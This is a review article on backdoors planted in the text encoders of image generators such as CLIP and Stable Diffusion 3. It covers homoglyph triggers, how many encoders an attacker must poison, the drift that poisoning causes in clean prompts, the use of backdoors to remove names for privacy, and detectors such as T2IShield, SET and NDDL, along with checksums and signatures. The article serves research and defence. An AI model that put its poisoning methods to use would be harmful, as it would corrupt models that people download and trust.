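The group developed the idea further and measured it more carefully in a study on privacy. CLIP learned from captions that name the people in the pictures, so it can connect many names with faces. An attacker can use this to find out whether someone's photographs were in the training data, by showing CLIP several photographs of the person and a list of possible names. If CLIP regularly picks the right name, their photographs probably were in the data.

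To prevent this, *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) uses a person's name as the trigger and a neutral word such as "human" as the target. It adds a third term to the student's loss, which penalises large changes from the original weights. The test used celebrities whom the attack had correctly identified, so the attack's success rate started at 100%. Removing the names reduced it to 0%, even with 64 names removed at once, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points.

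The researchers also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing Joe Biden, Adam Sandler and Arnold Schwarzenegger from separate copies of its text encoder. When a prompt then asked for a portrait of the removed man by name, the model generated someone who no longer looked like him, often with much the same pose and background as before.

A filter that deletes names from prompts would be simpler, but Hintersdorf and colleagues object that the developer would have to ship the list of names with the model, which would reveal who had asked for removal. The altered encoder contains no list, although someone with both the original and altered encoders could probably find many of the removed names by comparing their outputs.

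Removing the name "Arnold Schwarzenegger" doesn't remove nicknames or roles such as "Terminator". The researchers expect that these could still bring up the actor, though they didn't test it. They therefore also tried to remove faces from CLIP's image encoder by mapping photographs of a person to the average of many faces.

Removing faces from the image encoder worked for one or two people but had serious side effects for 64. The encoder's accuracy at identifying celebrities in general fell from 54% to 0.24%, so it could no longer tell apart even people who had not been chosen for removal. Removing 64 names from the text encoder left the same score at 52.7%. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that embeddings of faces lie much closer together than embeddings of captions containing names, which makes it hard to move some without moving others nearby.

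### Damage to clean prompts

A poisoned text encoder can fail to behave normally on clean prompts that are close to the backdoor's target. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) installed the Darmstadt target attribute backdoor for "black and white photo" in Stable Diffusion v1.4. When prompted with "a black and white photo of a cat" without any trigger, the original model produced a black-and-white picture, but the poisoned model produced one in colour.

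To measure this, Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects with six phrases such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo", which gave 120 prompts close to the backdoor's target. Another 120 prompts paired the same subjects with neutral words such as "photo". None contained the trigger. For each prompt x they computed how far its embedding had drifted:

drift(x) = 1 − S(E(x), E′(x))

On average, the black-and-white prompts drifted 9.43 times as much as the neutral ones. With a backdoor for blurry photographs, prompts about blur drifted 3.17 times as much as their controls. These ratios are large partly because the controls hardly drifted.

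The effect on the images is therefore more informative. Chen and Zhu generated images with both models from the same seeds and used a clean CLIP model to measure how well each image matched its prompt. The match stayed almost the same for neutral prompts but fell for black-and-white prompts, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The drop reached 0.10, or about a third, in the worst cases, but was smaller on average.

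A backdoor with "dog" as its target did much less damage. Prompts about dogs drifted 1.5 times as much as the controls, and the match between image and text showed no significant overall change (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu see serious failures among the worst-affected prompts, but their figures only weakly support this. At the 5% mark, the match had fallen by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for controls, and at the 1% mark it had fallen slightly more for the controls.

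Their explanation of the drift starts from the conflict between the two losses. The backdoor loss pulls many different triggered prompts towards the target, while the utility loss holds clean prompts in place. The target itself hardly moves, but the area around it becomes distorted. If Δ(x) is the difference between the two encoders' embeddings of x, then for a prompt a small step δ away from the target x₀,

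Δ(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δ(x₀) + J · δ

The first term is the target's own small shift. The matrix J describes how quickly the shift changes away from the target. If J is large, "grayscale photo" can move far even though "black and white photo" has barely moved. Chen and Zhu tested this by swapping one style phrase for another, and found that these small changes altered the shift more around black-and-white prompts than around neutral ones. They suspect that styles are affected more than objects because the encoder represents a style in much the same way across many prompts, while an object like a dog takes up a smaller, more compact area.

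The original tests missed the damage because they averaged over general prompts. If 50 out of 10,000 test captions ask for a black-and-white picture and the match falls by 0.10 for each of them, the overall average falls by only 0.0005, too little to notice. FID has the same weakness, and ImageNet accuracy depends on naming the object in a photograph, not its style. With the same black-and-white target, Lin and colleagues' poisoned encoder still got 86% of the details right on general clean prompts, slightly more than the rival method.

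The utility loss probably has the same weakness too. It uses randomly chosen captions, and few of them mention black-and-white images, so training does little to preserve how the encoder handles such prompts. The claim that clean prompts are unaffected therefore holds for general prompts, but not for prompts that ask for the attacker's target style.

It is less clear how much of the damage is specific to backdoors. Chen and Zhu also retrained a clean encoder on ordinary captions, but they tested it on general prompts, not black-and-white ones, so harmless retraining might cause some of the same drift. A backdoor that only added a new token and left the encoder's weights unchanged caused almost no damage to black-and-white prompts. That result is consistent with the damage coming from backdoors specifically or from retraining in general.

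The protective use had little effect on captions containing the neutral target word. Hintersdorf and colleagues checked these captions separately and found that they kept a similarity of at least 0.99 to the original after 64 names were removed.

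## What do the findings mean for people who use open image models today?

Struppek and colleagues put their backdoor only into CLIP's text encoder, which left open whether other encoders are just as vulnerable. Many newer open models combine several encoders: FLUX has two, Stable Diffusion 3 has three and HiDream-I1 has four. An attacker who alters only one encoder might fail, because the others still process the user's prompt correctly.

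### Three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3

Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), a different group at TU Darmstadt and hessian.AI, tested this in *Tuning Just Enough* by putting the Darmstadt backdoor into Stable Diffusion 3, which has three text encoders. Two are CLIP models. CLIP-L, which the 2023 study attacked, has 123 million weights, and CLIP-G has 695 million. The third, T5-XXL, is a language model with about 4.8 billion weights, or 85% of the three encoders' total.

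The researchers trained each encoder separately, with the same two losses as in 2023 and a Cyrillic о as the trigger. They generated images with each of the seven possible combinations of poisoned encoders. The table shows the smallest combination that worked about as well as poisoning all three. The last two columns are for a version of the attack that needs fewer resources.

| Attacker's aim | Encoders to poison | Success rate | Success rate, cheaper version | Share of encoder weights trained |
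|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole image | All three | 98% | 99% | 0.20% |
| Swap one object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 0.11% |
| Change the style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 0.14% |
| Change an action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 0.14% |

The whole-image attack succeeded only 70% of the time when just the two CLIP encoders were poisoned, probably because T5-XXL still supplied an embedding of the original prompt. An attacker needs to poison only CLIP-G to swap an object. Actions were the hardest target. Poisoning all three encoders succeeded only 76% of the time when the trigger was in "pointing" and the target was "touching", "holding" or "kissing". Chen and colleagues suspect that the way two figures interact depends partly on the denoising network, which they did not modify.

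The cheaper version uses low-rank adapters, a common way to adapt a large model without retraining all of it. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + B · A

If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers, while a 1,000 by 4 matrix B and a 4 by 1,000 matrix A contain 8,000 in total. For the object swap, training the smaller matrices reduced the number of trained weights from 695 million to 6.3 million.

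The test sets were small. Chen and colleagues used 50 captions for the whole-image and style attacks and had ChatGPT write simple prompts for the other two, so a difference of one or two points between methods means little. For the whole-image attack, they asked a question-answering model only whether the target was in the picture, so an image that also kept part of the user's scene would still have counted as a success. They tested the object swap only with the trigger in the word "dog", so the 100% result doesn't cover other words.

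Image quality on clean prompts hardly changed. FID rose from 24.46 to 25.99 after the whole-image attack with all three encoders fully retrained, and rose less after the other attacks. But the researchers measured FID on general captions, so they would probably have missed the damage that Chen and Zhu found in prompts close to the backdoor's target.

The method also worked on SDXL, an earlier model with two CLIP encoders. Retraining both encoders produced the attacker's object in 98% of images. The rival method EvilEdit produced it in 46%, though it had reached 100% on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Chen and colleagues tried only one target for each type of attack on SDXL. They cite earlier work on FLUX in which altering a single encoder, T5-XXL, turned a dog into a cat.

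So the answer to the question from 2023 is yes for these models. Extra encoders protect against some attacks but not others, and each is another file that a developer has to trust. Someone who checks only T5-XXL, by far the largest part of Stable Diffusion 3's text processing, would miss the encoder where a single backdoor is enough to swap an object.

### How detectors look for a trigger

A filter for foreign letters would catch a Cyrillic о, but not an emoji or a trigger that is an ordinary word, such as "male", which a service can hardly block. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor inside the image generator while it processes a prompt.

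T2IShield, a detector from 2024, looks for backdoor triggers by examining attention maps. Each token in a prompt has a map showing how strongly each region of the image draws on it through cross-attention. In a normal prompt, "boat" and "lake" have differently shaped maps. When a prompt contains an active trigger, the maps of all its tokens become more alike. One version of T2IShield measures the overall difference between the maps, and another compares their structure in more detail.

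The same team later found a clue in how the maps change over time. In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 1,500 clean prompts with 1,500 that contained a trigger from the Darmstadt method. They looked at the end marker. In clean prompts, attention moves away from it towards individual words as the image takes shape. With a trigger, this happens more slowly. The simpler of their two detectors adds up the following difference over a few steps:

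score = Σ [change in the end marker's map − average change in the other tokens' maps]

For example, if the end marker's map changes by 0.5 in one step and the other maps change by 0.3 on average, the step adds 0.2 to the score. If the end marker's map changes by only 0.1 and the average is the same, the step adds −0.2. Triggered prompts mostly scored below zero, while clean prompts mostly scored above zero.

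NaviT2I (2025) masks one token at a time and measures how much this changes the neuron activations (the numbers the network computes) in the early steps of generating an image. Masking "boat" should change them a lot, because it changes the meaning of the prompt. NaviT2I therefore divides the change in activations by the change in meaning, and flags a prompt if one token has far more influence than its meaning explains.

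These methods need access to the model's internals, but UFID, also from 2025, needs only the images the model generates. It makes several variations of a prompt, generates an image from each and compares the results. If the images stay nearly the same although the text has changed, a trigger may be controlling them.

Rewording a prompt can also defend against a backdoor. Replacing a word that contains a Cyrillic о with a synonym removes the trigger. One of the four defences in Lin and colleagues' benchmark changes letters and words in this way. According to Wang and colleagues, this method is good at stopping backdoors but poor at detecting them. The user gets a normal image and may never learn that the encoder is poisoned. Rewording is less reliable when the trigger looks like a natural part of the prompt, since the new version may keep it.

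### Two detectors from 2026

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, deliberately disturb the generator and measure how it reacts. Their detector, SET, multiplies the cross-attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax step:

softmax(λ · QKᵀ / √d) · V

Suppose an image region has a score of 2 for "boat" and 1 for "lake". Normally, with λ = 1, "boat" gets 73% of the weight. With λ = 0.2 it gets 55%, and with λ = 10 almost 100%. SET tries five such factors in the first five denoising steps and records how much the output changes each time. It needs no examples of the backdoor because it learns the usual pattern from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt whose pattern is too far from it.

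NDDL, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, also learns only from clean prompts. At every denoising step it summarises the attention maps, the half-finished image and the predicted noise in a list of numbers, r. A small network learns to predict the next list from the current one. The prediction error at step t is

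Eₜ = (1/d) · ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖²

where r̂ is the prediction and d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short stretches of the process and uses the highest average as the prompt's score, so that one unusual stretch doesn't disappear in the overall average. The middle of the process, steps 16 to 30 out of 50, was the most informative.

To find the trigger, NDDL replaces each word in turn with a filler such as "the" or "of" and checks whether the score drops. It identified the exact trigger of the Darmstadt backdoor in 96.0% of triggered prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 87.5% on version 3.5. Knowing the suspected trigger could help users more than a warning alone, because they can test that word in other prompts.

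The table shows how often each detector correctly classified prompts given to models with the Darmstadt backdoor. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first column comes from the SET study, which used 1,000 prompts, half of them with a trigger. The others come from the NDDL study, which used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack. STEDF, another recent detector, looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights and over the denoising steps.

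| Detector | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | v1.5 | SDXL | v3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 50.1% | 62.0% | 55.8% | 42.2% |
| T2IShield | 85.7% or 98.4%, depending on version | 85.5% | 81.3% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues' stronger version | 94.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| NaviT2I | 88.2% | 88.0% | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| STEDF | not tested | 96.2% | 96.5% | not tested |
| SET | 97.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
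| NDDL | not tested | 98.2% | 97.3% | 91.2% |

Several methods detect the Darmstadt backdoor well on the older models, but results for one of them, NaviT2I, differ between the two studies. It rated a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one 99.9% of the time in the SET study and 89.1% of the time in the NDDL study. The models are very similar, so the prompts are a likelier cause. The SET study used plain descriptions of photographs, while the NDDL study used prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of what people typed into Stable Diffusion. The lower figure is probably closer to what a user would see.

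SET's result also depends heavily on its settings. With 1,000 clean training prompts, it averaged 95.1% on the same ranking measure across five kinds of backdoor. With 800 prompts the average fell to 61.8%, and with 1,200 it fell to 44.5%, which is worse than guessing. SET may therefore not work on a new model without careful adjustment, and a user without a known backdoor to test against couldn't tell whether the adjustment had worked.

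Some later backdoors were designed to escape detectors. On one of them, SET's accuracy fell to 64.9%, and the older methods were at best slightly better than guessing.

NDDL's 98.2% accuracy may be too low for everyday use, because half the test prompts contained a trigger and few real prompts would. If 100 out of a million prompts had a trigger, and NDDL misclassified 1.8% of both triggered and clean prompts, it would catch about 98 triggered prompts and raise about 18,000 false alarms. With that many false alarms, a service couldn't block every flagged prompt. Detectors seem more useful for testing a suspicious model before deployment, when a tester can examine words that repeatedly raise an alarm.

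A developer who finds a poisoned encoder can easily remove the backdoor by replacing the encoder with a genuine copy. In most cases, checking an encoder before using it would be even easier.

### What file scans and signatures can prove

Many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, so a malicious file can take over a computer as soon as someone loads it. Security scanners look for such instructions, but a poisoned text encoder doesn't need them. It can have the same layers and number of weights as the original, with slightly different values, none of which looks malicious on its own. PyTorch's restricted mode, which loads only the weights, keeps out most harmful code but still loads the altered values.

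Model-sharing platforms mostly check for harmful code, if they check at all. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five platforms. Only Hugging Face, which hosted more than 2.1 million models, had documented security scans. It checks every upload for malware, lists suspicious components in pickle files and looks for accidentally published passwords and keys. Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan the models. A model that passes every scan gets a "Safe" label. The other four platforms were Kaggle, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub. PyTorch Hub can run loading code from any public GitHub repository.

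A file labeled "Safe" can still contain harmful code. Digregorio and colleagues found six new flaws in loading software that was meant to be secure, and showed that an attacker could exploit them with shared files that Hugging Face's scanners don't detect. The label is even less useful for spotting a poisoned encoder, since the scans don't test whether a prompt produces the right image.

A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, is more useful against the Darmstadt attack. With a modern method, any change to the file produces a different checksum. Developers who use CLIP's encoder unchanged can compare their copy's checksum with the original's. If the two match, the file is unchanged. The original's checksum has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, because someone who sets up a fake download page can also publish the poisoned file's checksum there.

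An encoder's checksum also changes when someone saves the same weights in another format or does harmless further training, such as homoglyph unlearning, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the encoder is poisoned. A malicious adapter distributed as a separate file leaves the encoder's checksum unchanged, so developers have to check every add-on too.

A publisher can add a digital signature to a file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. This would expose a changed copy passed off as OpenAI's, but it can't show that the publisher's training data was clean or that nobody stole the key. A valid signature from an unknown person proves only that this person signed the file.

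Downloading a model from a well-known publisher's official page helps protect against the misleading web addresses that Struppek and colleagues describe, but it relies on the publisher having kept its account secure and trained the model properly. For an ordinary user of Stable Diffusion, an official copy with a matching checksum is still much stronger evidence against a backdoor than a clean malware scan. Models that hobbyists have retrained are harder to check, because there may be no trusted version to compare them with.

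### No known case in real use

There appears to be no public report of anyone using a poisoned text encoder against real users. Digregorio and colleagues cite research that found 91 malicious model files on Hugging Face in three months, and by April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models there. Those findings concern files that could harm the computer loading them, not encoders that produce the wrong picture.

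The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has happened, because the platforms' scans don't check for changed behaviour and users may dismiss a strange image as an ordinary mistake. But attackers may also have little reason to try. A file that runs code can give them control of a computer, while a poisoned encoder only makes the model produce an unwanted image when the victim's prompt contains the trigger.

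### The case for and against open models

*Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) considers whether developers should publish their models despite the risk of backdoors and other attacks.

Attackers can study an open model on their own computers and then use what they learn against products built on it. They can also find out more easily whether someone's data was used in training. If a hospital trained a model on its cancer patients' data, for instance, an attacker could learn that a particular person had been treated there. Deleting someone's data from a website doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Many publishers also release models without the training data, so outsiders can't check the data for tampering.

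However, independent researchers can look for faults in an open model and help fix them. Developers can adapt it with relatively little data of their own, so they have to collect less private information. Even privacy attacks can be useful, because people can use them to show that a company trained a model on their pictures without permission. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of Getty Images, which accused the company behind Stable Diffusion of using its photographs without a licence.

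Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that the benefits of open models outweigh the drawbacks, particularly for large language models and image generators. This is a judgement, since they don't measure either. Later detection results support part of their argument, because the better detectors examine a model's internals, which outsiders can do only if the model is open. Those detectors classified between 81% and 98% of prompts correctly, while UFID, the only detector that works from images alone, did little better than guessing.

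Their argument that public review improves quality applies better to well-known original models than to altered copies. Thousands of people may have examined CLIP, but perhaps nobody has examined the copy that a tutorial links to. Customers of a closed service don't have to choose between copies, but they can't inspect the encoder themselves and have to rely on the provider to do it.
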